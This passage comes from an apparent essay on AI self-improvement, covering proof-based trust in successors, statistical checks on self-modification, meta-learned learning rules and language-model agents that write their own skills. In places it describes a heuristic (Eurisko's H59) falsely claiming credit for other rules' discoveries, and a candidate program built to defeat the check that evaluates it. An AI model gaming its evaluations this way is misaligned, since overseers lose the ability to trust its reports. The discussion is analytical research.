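One way to let an agent trust its successor is to give the agent a stronger proof system than the successor has. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉. After a hundred generations, the agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve any successor on these grounds. Each generation can also prove less than its parent could, which is the opposite of what a self-improving system needs.

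Another way is to use an endless sequence of systems that each trust the next. The obvious version is inconsistent, but a more elaborate one avoids the contradiction by making trust depend on a condition that each agent can check for its own place in the sequence. That condition would fail only if standard set theory were contradictory. The construction works mathematically, but its condition has nothing to do with the agent's task or its successor's competence, so it looks more like a trick than a reason for trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered their solutions partial and extended them only crudely to agents that reason with probabilities.

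Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this with agents that maximise expected utility and choose the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. They prove that an agent that plans its responses to all possible situations at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. But this agent has already made all its decisions, so it has no later ones to trust.

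For an agent that makes one decision at a time, their theorem needs the stronger assumption that the agent never faces a certain kind of trap. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press. Two green presses pay $10, two red presses pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. An agent that expects to press red the other time will press red this time too, and get $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues concede that ruling out such traps comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, and they go on to try more detailed assumptions.

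These results concern stability. An agent with no wish to change itself will keep its goals, which matters a great deal for safety, but it won't become smarter that way. To improve, it also needs a way to recognise a better version of itself.

### Trusting one's future beliefs

People often trust their later judgment without being able to prove it will be right. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical version of this trust for a reasoner that assigns probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or refuted.

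Their method resembles a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out true, and its price each day is the reasoner's current probability that it is true. The method sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If statements of a certain kind keep turning out true, a trader could profit by buying shares in them at low prices, so the prices have to rise. The reasoner therefore learns to believe such statements well before it can prove them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by the same researchers, compares the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

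The reasoner can form beliefs about its own later beliefs too. Roughly, its trust in them has this form:

Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

If the reasoner learns that it will later give φ a probability above *p*, it should now give φ a probability of at least about *p*. This replaces "if I prove it, it is true" with "if I become confident of it, it is probably true".

The exact version fails because of self-reference. Let χ be the statement "my later probability for χ will be below *p*". If the reasoner learns that its later probability for χ will be above *p*, it knows that χ is false and should give it a probability near zero. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by letting the reasoner see its later probability only approximately, and they prove that it then comes to trust its future beliefs.

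The 2017 account lists the method's limitations. It uses its resources inefficiently, it doesn't choose actions, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. It also shows how a program can trust what it will come to believe after more computation, but not how it can trust a version of itself rewritten to work differently. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* proposes a design for self-improvement that requires only approximate trust in a successor, over a limited period.

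### Alexander's argument that lone creators run down

In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) draws a more pessimistic conclusion about idealised AGIs. Under the Knight-Darwin Law, a principle in Darwin's work, no line of organisms can fertilise itself for ever without occasionally crossing with another individual. Alexander argues that a similar law holds for AGIs that create AGIs.

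His measure of intelligence uses ordinals, which extend the whole numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1 and so on. He defines a family of programs built up from programs that print nothing. A program belongs to the family if everything it prints belongs, and its value is the smallest ordinal greater than the values of everything it prints.

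| What the program prints | Its value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the program with value 0 | 1 |
| Only the program with value 1 | 2 |
| Programs with values 0, 1, 2 and so on, for ever | ω |
| Only the program with value ω | ω + 1 |

An AGI's score is the smallest ordinal above the values of all the programs it knows belong to the family. Alexander argues that reaching much higher values takes creativity and the ability to generalise, because an AGI has to find new techniques, not just repeat old ones. No AGI can reach the upper limit of this scale, because no program can list the whole family.

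Suppose an AGI called X creates another called Y. Alexander assumes that both are truthful, meaning that everything they know is true, and that X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. The argument then has four steps:

1. X writes a program P that prints everything Y would list if someone told it to spend eternity naming members of the family. X can build P out of Y's code without running any of it.
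2. Because X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that everything P prints belongs to the family.
3. So X knows that P itself belongs. P's value is greater than that of any program Y knows to belong, and it equals Y's score.
4. X's score must be greater than P's value, so it is greater than Y's.

If Y creates a third AGI under the same conditions, the score falls again. A falling sequence of ordinals always ends. Any step down from ω, for example, lands on a whole number, from which only finitely many steps down remain. So a chain in which each AGI alone creates the next under these conditions can't go on for ever, let alone produce ever more intelligent AGIs by this measure. The argument also covers an AGI that rewrites itself, if it knows the new version's code and truthfulness beforehand.

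Two AGIs could avoid this limit if each wrote half of a third one's code and kept its half secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can know that the new AGI is truthful, but neither knows its whole code, so neither can write P. However, if a single AGI created both partners and could infer the code and truthfulness of what they would build, the new AGI would still score below the AGI that created them.

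The score measures mathematical knowledge, not speed. Alexander accepts that Y could be much faster than X and better at solving practical problems. He also answers the objection that an AGI could print a copy of itself, which would obviously be as intelligent as the original. The AGI could do this, but an idealised truthful AGI that knows its own code can't know that it is truthful, so it couldn't know that its copy was truthful either.

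The theorem depends on the assumption that X knows Y to be truthful. If X is only 99.9 percent sure of it, the second step fails, and the theorem sets no limit on Y's score. People who train a neural network can read all its code and weights, but they don't know that everything it believes is true. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent them from building something that knows more mathematics than they do. Like the line from T₁₀₀ down to T₀, it shows that a creator that must be sure of its successor has to settle for a weaker one.

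### Replacing proof with tests

A self-improving system could accept a change because it did well on tests, but the result might be due to luck. Wu and colleagues simulated a program that had 36 functions to integrate and could choose among seven settings for how finely to divide up the calculation. In one set of 2,000 runs, the program adopted any new setting that beat the current one on eight sampled comparisons. In 76.5 percent of those runs, it adopted at least one setting that was no real improvement.

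Their remedy is to retest each promising candidate on fresh data and to make the tests progressively stricter. The system starts with an allowance for error, say 5 percent over its whole life. The *k*-th test may use 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] of this allowance, so the first test may have a 2.5 percent chance of accepting a change that is not an improvement, the second about 0.83 percent, and the third about 0.42 percent. These chances never add up to more than 5 percent, however many tests the system runs. There is therefore at least a 95 percent probability that every change the system adopts is a real improvement on the chosen measure.

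Confirming a small improvement takes a lot of evidence. By Wu and colleagues' formula for a simple version of the test, about 2,000 comparisons are enough for an 80 percent chance of confirming a gain of 10 percentage points on the first attempt, but a gain of one point requires about 200,000. Unlike a Gödel machine, the system also doesn't check whether adopting a change now is better than continuing to search.

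*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) gives a more pessimistic result for safety checks that classify changes as safe or unsafe from imperfect evidence. Suppose such a check evaluates a million proposed changes, and its chances of accepting an unsafe one must add up to no more than 1 across all of them. If the evidence separates safe from unsafe changes by one standard deviation, the check can accept at most about 87 changes, even if all million are safe. A check that could prove half of them safe would accept about 500,000.

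Such proofs are possible for small changes. If a system is safe by some margin, and there is a known limit on how much its behaviour can shift for a given change in its weights, then any small enough change is safe. Scrivens applied this to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the check accepted about 35 percent of safe changes, although the guarantee depended on an estimate of that limit. Proving that a change is safe is much easier than proving that it is an improvement. The ceiling of 87 also assumes that the evidence about each change is always equally weak. Longer tests would separate good changes from bad ones more clearly, but would use more resources.

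However, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check can be perfect, by constructing a candidate that defeats the check. Suppose the current program outputs 0 where the right answer is 1. The candidate runs the check on itself, then outputs 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check is wrong either way, because the candidate is no better than the current program if accepted and is an improvement if rejected. Making the check random or keeping it secret doesn't remove the problem. A check that accepts only proved improvements is never wrong when it accepts, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements.

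This is a worst case, and ordinary candidates don't contain a copy of the check used to evaluate them. The same paper's result about time limits seems more relevant in practice. A check that tests a fixed number of candidates for a fixed time can reliably find an improvement on the timed test. But the program can get worse overall as its score rises, even if no candidate is designed to fool the test. For example, a program might solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, and so score 0. If each update makes it fast enough on one task and breaks another, five updates raise its score to 5 but reduce the number of tasks it can solve from ten to five. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

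A learner can also improve its score without learning anything, by becoming too flexible. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider a program that uses a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. With degree *d*, it can fit any labels on *d* + 1 points, even random ones. If the degree keeps pace with the amount of data, a perfect fit is no evidence of learning. Wang and colleagues prove that a general guarantee of learning holds under self-modification only if the learner's flexibility has a limit. They recommend accepting a change only if it clearly improves performance on separate data and keeps flexibility within a limit set by the amount of data available.

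The agent in their model changes itself only with proof that its utility will rise immediately, which doesn't protect its ability to learn. However, the guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data, and large neural networks often learn well when they are flexible enough to memorise their training data. An agent that exceeds the limit may therefore still learn, though without the guarantee.

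### Do people and working systems need proof?

Schmidhuber argues that the limits of proof should not worry anyone, because people can't do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. This seems wrong, because people can find improvements without proof. James Lind had no proof that citrus fruit would cure scurvy, and AI developers adopt new training methods because they do well in experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system that edits its own code, also uses tests instead of the proof Schmidhuber required.

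Critical rationalists would add that nobody ever has the certainty the Gödel machine requires. Its proofs depend on axioms about its hardware and environment, which its makers could only have learned from observation. So even a system that accepts nothing without proof relies on evidence, but that evidence is built into its axioms before it starts, and it can't easily revise them.

Supporters of the work on tiling agents have a good reply. A self-improving AI might make far more changes to itself than any person has. If it makes a billion changes, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious harm, it should expect about a thousand harmful ones. Ordinary human confidence isn't enough at that scale. But this argument holds only if the system can't find and undo its mistakes, and a program can keep a copy of its earlier self and go back to it.

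A system can undo a bad change only if it notices the mistake. The most dangerous change is therefore one that damages its ability to notice mistakes, like Eurisko's rule for claiming false credit. Wu and colleagues deal with this as Lenat did, by putting the tests, the test data and the record of the error allowance where the system can't edit them. Changing any of these needs a separate justification, whereas a Gödel machine could in principle approve a better way of judging its own changes, if it could find the proof.

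## Neural networks that learn their own learning rule

Lenat wrote Eurisko's heuristics in a form a person could read, and a Gödel machine would need a proof before it changed anything. Neural networks can become better at learning without readable heuristics or proofs. In meta-learning, a program varies how a learner learns and keeps the variations that bring better results, without anyone having to explain why they work. Meta-learning therefore tests whether a learner can improve without explicit knowledge about learning.

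### Two loops and a step size

Meta-learning has an inner loop, which learns a task such as recognising handwritten digits, and an outer loop, which adjusts how the inner loop learns so that later runs go better.

The smallest useful example is a learner with a single weight, *w*. Its loss, which measures how badly it is doing, is ½*hw*², where *h* determines how sharply the loss curves. The best value of *w* is 0, so *w* is also the learner's error. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, moves each weight against the slope of the loss. Here the slope is *hw*, so with a step size of *a*, one step changes *w* to:

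*w* − *ahw* = (1 − *ah*)*w*

If *h* = 4 and *a* = 0.1, each step leaves 60 percent of the error, and about 0.6 percent remains after ten steps.

The outer loop adjusts *a*. Starting from *w* = 1, the loss after one step is ½*h*(1 − *ah*)², and its slope with respect to *a* is −*h*²(1 − *ah*). At *a* = 0.1 this is −9.6, so a larger step size would lower the loss. A meta-gradient is a slope like this one, which measures how a change in the learning rule affects the result of learning. If the outer loop repeatedly moves *a* against the slope by 0.01 times its size, *a* goes from 0.1 to 0.196, 0.231 and 0.243, and approaches 0.25, where the learner removes the whole error in one step.

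The program found the best step size for *h* = 4 without being told the general rule, 1/*h*, which it still has no way to express. If *h* = 10, a step size of 0.25 multiplies the error by −1.5 each time, so *w* goes from 1 to −1.5, then 2.25, and after ten steps the error is almost 58 times as large as at the start. The original step size of 0.1 would have solved this task in one step. The learned step size is thus an inductive bias toward tasks with a curvature near 4. Training on both tasks would lead to a compromise step size of 1/7, which leaves about 43 percent of the error on each task after one step.

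A better rule would measure the slope at two values of *w*, divide the change in slope by the change in *w* to get *h*, and use a step size of 1/*h*. This works for any positive *h*. But an outer loop that can only adjust *a* can't find this rule, however many tasks it trains on, because the rule isn't a single value of *a*. Someone has to widen the search to include rules that use earlier slopes.

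### Learning algorithms for images

An ordinary neural network learns through backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. In *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) used an outer loop to search for an alternative. They replaced every weight with a tiny network that has its own memory. All the tiny networks share about 2,400 parameters, which act as the learning algorithm, while their memories hold about 257,200 numbers that change as the system learns. The outer loop tuned the parameters so that the system, starting from random memories, would make as few mistakes as possible on 500 images of handwritten digits.

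The system could then learn, without backpropagation, to classify pictures of clothing, which it had never seen. When both methods processed one image at a time, it learned faster than gradient descent, although its final performance on clothing was slightly worse. In a test with two examples of each digit, it almost always got the second one right, while gradient descent made many mistakes. Kirsch and Schmidhuber concluded that, unlike gradient descent, their system learns by quickly associating images with labels, which nobody had designed it to do.

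The system has so few shared parameters that it can store little about particular tasks, so the outer loop has to find something more general. A conventional network without this restriction did much worse on the clothing images. The researchers tested only small problems, however, and the system did not quite match gradient descent in its usual setting, with large batches of data. In KAUST's *A machine that learns to learn*, Schmidhuber asks whether meta-learning could produce a self-improving AI limited only by computability and physics. This experiment is far from that, and it relied on a human insight about learning.

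In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) removed the restriction and made the training much more varied instead. They made thousands of tasks from the digit images by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels differently for each task, then trained an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on different numbers of them. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them, and with more, it learned to recognise which of its training tasks it was facing. It learned to learn a new task from examples only when it was trained on at least 8,192 tasks.

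After 99 labelled pictures of clothing, this transformer classified the next one correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Kirsch and Schmidhuber's design and 51 percent for gradient descent. Varied experience had replaced most of the bias that people had built in. On colour photographs, its accuracy was only 19 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 45 percent when Kirsch and colleagues first passed the photographs through a network that had already learned to recognise objects. Prior knowledge of the subject helped far more here than a new learning algorithm, as critical rationalists would expect.

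### Byrnes's case for human design

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) argued that people, rather than an automated search, would invent an AGI's learning algorithm. He expected searches to help by tuning settings such as the step size. But he said that people had directly invented, understood and programmed every well-known learning algorithm, and for good reasons.

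Automated search suits programs that are too complicated for people to write but quick to run. An image classifier has to capture things like the shapes and colours of trucks, and it can process thousands of images per second, so a search can test it millions of times. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, such as that things are often made of other things, but a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

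Slow runs also limit how much an outer loop can discover. A commenter objected that a 2021 evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues had invented temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects each prediction of future reward using later predictions. Byrnes replied that the search had chosen only one formula, which by his count contained at most 104 bits, about as much as 13 typed characters. Humans had written the code around it, which he guessed ran to thousands of lines. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a range of possible formulas wide enough to include known methods.

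Byrnes also argued that a black-box network could run orders of magnitude slower than a program whose developers understood it. For example, if a network needs to sort a list and its designers didn't foresee this, it may have to sort by multiplying matrices, which is far slower than ordinary sorting code. Another commenter expected the slowdown to be well under a factor of ten.

Several commenters pointed out that a search by gradient descent had already produced a learner nobody designed. The language model GPT-3 could read an article and answer questions about it without any change to its weights. Byrnes agreed that this was impressive but thought the ability was limited. To learn linear algebra, a person has to build many new ideas on top of one another, and he doubted that a model could do this with fixed weights.

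### A reinforcement-learning rule discovered by machine

Byrnes thought it telling that, as far as he knew, no attempt to discover a learning algorithm from scratch had led to state-of-the-art results. The year before, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had made a serious attempt to automate the discovery of rules for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. A later project by some of the same researchers at Google DeepMind got much further. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published this work in *Nature* and describe the method, DiscoRL, in *disco rl*.

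A human-designed rule typically has an agent predict something specific, such as the total reward it will receive after each action, and tells it how to correct those predictions. In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network takes the place of this rule. It works as follows:

1. Many agents play different games. Each produces probabilities for its next action, along with extra predictions that have no predefined meaning.
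2. The meta-network reads a short stretch of an agent's experience, including its rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for its action probabilities and predictions.
3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. At first the meta-network is random, so the targets are useless.
4. After a series of such updates, the outer loop measures how well the agents play and calculates a meta-gradient for the meta-network's weights, just as in the step-size example.

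Once this process ends, the meta-network stays fixed and can train new agents from scratch. Disco57 is the rule learned from 57 Atari video games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it outperformed all previously published human-designed rules on those games, with an interquartile mean score of 13.86. It also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games it had not trained on. In the dungeon game NetHack, it came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without rewards or subtasks designed for that game.

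Training on more varied games made the rule more general, as it had for the image learners. The later rule Disco103 also trained on ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional environments. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark. It reached human level in the survival game Crafter and came close to the best existing method in the puzzle game Sokoban, though it had never trained on either. The search took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips.

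The meta-network had also learned a use for some of the extra predictions. These predictions often spike just before large rewards and carry information about how varied the agent's later actions will be. Standard predictions of total reward miss some of this information.

### Tests of the discovered rule in 2026

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined the memory that Disco103 carries from one update to the next. In a simple game of catching a ball, the rule worked even when rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than usual. When Luo erased the memory after every update, the rule no longer worked with the smaller rewards. So the rule had learned to adjust to the scale of a task, similar to measuring *h*.

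Other strengths were less certain. When Luo reversed the effects of the agent's actions, Disco103 seemed to recover better than DQN, a human-designed rule from 2015, but the advantage disappeared once both could store the same amount of past experience. In a test of exploration, where the agent must make a long sequence of correct moves to reach the reward, Disco103 could not reliably complete longer sequences than DQN could.

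Disco103 had trained only agents that learn alone. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used it for agents that learn alongside a partner. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07 points, but the agent trained by Disco103 scored 0.12 points lower than before when paired with its partner's original version. The team's improvement therefore came from elsewhere, which the team's score alone would not show. Disco103 did better in a cooking game, where its agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained by a human-designed rule scored only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, though they scored 18.5 with their own.

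Disco103 compared least favorably in *GREMLIN*, where Gaspard (2026) trained small agents on six human-designed tasks. It did worse than DQN on four of them, including the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders, both of which had been used to discover it. But Gaspard's agents read the game's memory instead of the screen, had a different architecture, and trained for far fewer steps than the agents in the original evaluation. A learned rule can therefore depend on the kind of agent it trains as well as on the task, much as the step size of 0.25 depends on *h*.

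Gaspard's main aim was to find out whether randomly generated neural networks could serve as training games, which would give an outer loop an unlimited supply of tasks. After training on 16 such games, the new rule did better than its untrained version on all 26 games, including the six designed by humans, but it did worse than DQN on all six. The search used less than a hundredth as much experience as the one for Disco57, so it is unclear whether more training would close the gap.

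### How much of Byrnes's argument survives?

DiscoRL shows that a machine can invent a state-of-the-art learning algorithm. It also partly avoids the problem of slow runs, because the outer loop doesn't have to wait for an agent to finish learning. It can calculate a meta-gradient after a short series of updates, and each meta-gradient gives a direction of change for every weight in the meta-network. The resulting rule is a neural network rather than a short formula, and its makers can only partly explain what its predictions mean. Luo still describes much of it as a black box.

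However, people designed the agents' architecture, some of their predictions, the way they move towards their targets, and the procedure that improves the meta-network. In a commentary in *Nature*, Lehman (2025) says the main conceptual advance is a new range of rules to search, wide enough to include new ones but smooth enough to search effectively. He argues that fundamentally different ideas about reinforcement learning lie outside this range, and that including them would take human insight. The step-size example has the same limitation, since adjusting *a* cannot lead to the rule that measures *h*.

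Short series of updates also work best when a better way of learning soon raises the score. If its benefits appeared only after months of study, the outer loop would have very few results to learn from, and Byrnes's argument would apply again. Lehman adds that nobody knows how to design reliable rewards for complex real-world tasks. This problem didn't arise with the games because they came with scores.

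The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a bigger problem for Byrnes's view of language models. He doubts that a model could build new ideas on top of one another without changing its weights, but OpenAI's model presumably found the proofs without any such change. He could still point out that people invented the transformer and the algorithm that trained it.

None of these systems improves its own outer loop. DiscoRL's agents learn better with each version of the rule, but the procedure that produces the next version stays the same. These systems improve the machinery of learning, at what Yudkowsky called the cognitive level, but without the closed loop he had in mind.

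### Evolution as an outer loop

Lehman compares meta-learning to human evolution, in which a slow process produced a faster one. Natural selection is the outer loop, and an animal's learning during its life is the inner loop. Selection produced the human brain without any knowledge of how learning works, so creating a general learner doesn't strictly require such explicit knowledge. But this doesn't tell us how likely such a search is to succeed, because anyone who can ask the question must live on a planet where it did.

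The brain also resembles Kirsch and Schmidhuber's design in that the genome, like their 2,400 shared parameters, mostly has to specify how to learn. Byrnes notes that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has more than 100 trillion connections. He admits that the number of connections is a poor measure of stored information, but the gap is so large that the genome can hold very little of what an adult knows.

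Evolution was slow because it worked without understanding. With 25 years to a generation, 100,000 years allows only 4,000 rounds of selection, although each round tests a whole population. Byrnes expects that if one run of an early AGI took months, its programmers would not wait through thousands of runs, but would look at what went wrong, form a hypothesis, and test it on something smaller. People developed aircraft this way. Similarly, someone who works out that the best step size is 1/*h* can set it for any known curvature *h*, while an outer loop that only adjusts *a* has to search again whenever *h* changes.

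## Language-model agents that write down how to learn

A rule like setting the step size to 1/*h* fits in one sentence, and anyone can apply it to a new task. Language models can write and follow such rules, so researchers have built agents whose weights stay fixed while their written knowledge about how to work and learn grows. These agents are the closest existing systems to the AGI that critical rationalists describe, which becomes smarter only by learning.

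### Notes and skills

A model with fixed weights starts each session with only what it learned in training and the text its scaffold supplies. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how current coding agents carry knowledge from one session to the next. The scaffold loads files of standing instructions into every session. Anthropic's Claude Code also saves notes that the agent writes for itself and reloads them in later sessions.

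Notes of this sort take up space in every session, even when they are irrelevant. Skills avoid this. A skill is a folder with a name, a short description, written instructions for a class of tasks, and sometimes scripts or reference material. The scaffold at first shows the model only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. The model then loads the instructions for any skill it identifies as relevant and opens the other files as needed.

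A useful skill can be very specific. One for spreadsheets warns that some programs don't evaluate formulas, so the agent should calculate the values itself and enter those. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in online collections, including some duplicates. A typical skill has roughly 800 words of instructions.

### Skills written before any attempt

Li and colleagues also measured how much skills help by having 18 combinations of model and scaffold attempt 87 tasks with and without them. The tasks came from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and human contributors supplied the skills for each one. On average, the skills raised the pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. A typical skill would probably help less, because Li and colleagues chose unusually good skills and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

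They then asked three of the agents to write their own skills. In one session, the model read the task and, without solving it, wrote instructions for tasks of that type. In a new session, the same model attempted the task with only those instructions.

| Agent | Pass rate without skills | Change with people's skills | Change with its own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
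| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

All three agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skills, sometimes writing them interfered with solving the task, and sometimes the skills contained errors stated with confidence. *SkillAxe* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) reports that in an earlier version of the benchmark, the models' own skills made no measurable difference, while skills written by people added 16.2 points.

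The models gained nothing, which is not surprising, because they wrote the skills before attempting the task and had little to draw on except what they already knew. Skills written by people contained things the models did not know. They helped most in natural science, where they added 28.8 points, and added only 9.7 points in mathematics, where the models needed less help. A skill can also do harm when a model already has a good method. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that in the earlier version, skills written by people cut the pass rate on one such task by 39.3 points because they conflicted with what the model would otherwise have done.

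### Skills drawn from experience

Models write better skills when they can learn from attempts or revise what they have written. Gautam and colleagues had models diagnose and rewrite their own skills without access to correct answers or tests, which closed 47 to 67 percent of the gap to human-written skills. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that an agent built to create, evaluate and manage its own skills scored 85.2 percent on the tasks those skills covered, compared with 81.2 percent using human-written skills and 74.9 percent using none. In Claude Code and Codex, self-created skills did slightly worse than human-written ones. So the SkillsBench result holds for skills written in advance, but not for everything a model writes.

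*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of learning from attempts. Six models tried tasks in five areas, including web search and software engineering. Another model, or sometimes the same one, read the records, listed what had worked and what hadn't, merged the lists, and turned them into a skill. The model that had made the attempts then used the skill on new tasks in the same area. Its performance improved in 75 percent of the 150 combinations tested and fell in most of the others. Skills based only on failures were consistently the worst, presumably because an agent can learn from them what to avoid but not what to do.

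Being good at a task did not make a model good at writing down how to do it. GPT-5.4 was the best of the six at spreadsheets, but the skills it wrote helped the other models least. The most helpful spreadsheet skills came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much weaker model. Good's argument requires more intelligent systems to be better at improving things, but at least in this experiment, the model best at spreadsheets was not.

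Models were also bad at judging skills. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would work better. It chose correctly 46.4 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the skills' actual performance differed by at least five percentage points, it usually preferred the worse one, choosing correctly only 15.8 percent of the time.

An automated comparison of good and bad skills then found three features that predicted success: an explanation of how a failure comes about, specific actions to take, and a list of risky actions to avoid. Using these criteria, GPT-5.4 picked the better skill 73.8 percent of the time, though the criteria came from the same pairs it was judging. Models given the criteria wrote skills that did better in all nine tests, by an average of 1.55 points. Plausible advice about clarity, completeness and tone made the skills worse in six of the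 nine.

These criteria are meta-knowledge gained by measuring results. The plausible advice might have survived any amount of discussion, but it failed as soon as someone tried it. Critical rationalists accept criticism by argument as well as by experiment, but in this case only the experiment exposed the flaw.

### Who should control the learning?

In that study, the researchers decided what the models would practise, how they would learn from it, and how to measure success. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that an agent can't keep improving across many fields unless it takes over much of this work. They draw on the psychology of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, and divide what the agent needs into three parts:

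- **Metacognitive knowledge:** what it can and can't do, what a task demands, and which ways of learning are available.
- **Metacognitive planning:** deciding what to learn next and how.
- **Metacognitive evaluation:** checking whether the plan is working and using the answer to make better plans.

Their example is an athlete who takes up a new sport. She knows she has endurance but little agility, so she plans drills that start with the basics. She tracks how many of her passes succeed, and when practising alone stops helping, she looks for a coach.

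Most self-improving agents leave these decisions to people. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model answers questions and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Its designers chose the questions, the training method and the measure of success. Liu and van der Schaar say such a loop can fail in two ways. The agent may move to a field where the loop doesn't work, such as one without a list of correct answers. Or the agent may improve until the loop no longer helps it, for example by becoming better at producing answers than at checking them.

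Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, controls more of its own learning. It saves each new skill as a short program and chooses its next task based on what it can already do. It did better choosing its own tasks than following a curriculum designed by an expert. But Voyager acquires every skill by the same method, and Liu and van der Schaar found few systems, if any, that revise how they learn.

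Liu and van der Schaar admit that the evidence for their view is preliminary. A critical rationalist could reply that guessing and criticism is also a fixed procedure, yet people have used it to improve every other method they have. On this view, STaR's loop is a problem because it is narrow, and making it changeable would help only if the changes could make it more general. Liu and van der Schaar don't want agents to have complete control over their learning, since an agent might get stuck in useless activity or drift away from human values. They suggest that people set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them.

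### Meta-TTL: learning how to learn from a failed attempt

Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTL*, automated one of these tasks, working out what to change after an attempt. "TTL" stands for test-time learning, which means learning while doing a task instead of during training. The system has an inner and an outer loop, like the meta-learning systems, but what it learns is a page or more of English:

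1. A model called the actor attempts a task, such as a text adventure game. The task then resets.
2. A second model, the meta-agent, reads the record of all attempts so far and rewrites the actor's instructions. Nothing else carries over to the next attempt.
3. The meta-agent follows instructions of its own, the meta-prompt, which explain how to draw lessons from attempts.
4. In the outer loop, a model reviews a whole series of attempts and proposes a better meta-prompt. The system adopts it only if the actor then learns better, on average, across a set of validation tasks.

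The measure of learning gives later attempts more weight. In one series on the game *Balances*, the actor scored 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 and 25 points. Counting the first attempt once, the second twice and so on raises the average from 16.7 to 18.8. The table gives this weighted average as a share of the maximum score. The actor was Gemini 3 Flash and the meta-agent was GPT-5.

| Tasks | Original meta-prompt | Best rival method | Learned meta-prompt |
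|---|---|---|---|
| Games used to learn the meta-prompt | 0.215 | 0.323 | 0.396 |
| New games | 0.286 | 0.325 | 0.414 |
| New tasks on familiar kinds of website | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.693 |
| Tasks on unfamiliar kinds of website | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.766 |
| Customer service in an unfamiliar industry | 0.433 | 0.525 | 0.583 |

The most informative comparison is between the original and learned meta-prompts, because everything else in the system is the same, including the models. On new games, the better instructions about how to learn raised the score by about 45 percent.

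Lou and colleagues found three strategies in the learned meta-prompts. The meta-agent works out whether an attempt failed because the actor didn't follow its instructions or because the instructions were wrong. It keeps verified findings with the conditions in which they held. It also preserves the best approach so far, adding only small experiments to it.

The series on *Balances* illustrates these strategies. The actor had to solve a puzzle involving a pair of scales. The meta-agent suggested casting a certain spell on them, but the game rejected it when the actor tried. Since the actor had followed the instructions exactly, the meta-agent dropped the idea instead of rewording it. It then correctly inferred from earlier records that a silver coin had to replace a bronze one. Every set of instructions began with the commands already known to earn points, so the wrong guesses did not lower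 the score.

This is very close to guessing and criticism. The meta-prompt for customer service also contains a rule that Eurisko could have used: "Credit guidance only when the behavior occurred and the relevant result improved." Under that rule, a heuristic like H59 would have received no credit for adding its name to other rules' discoveries.

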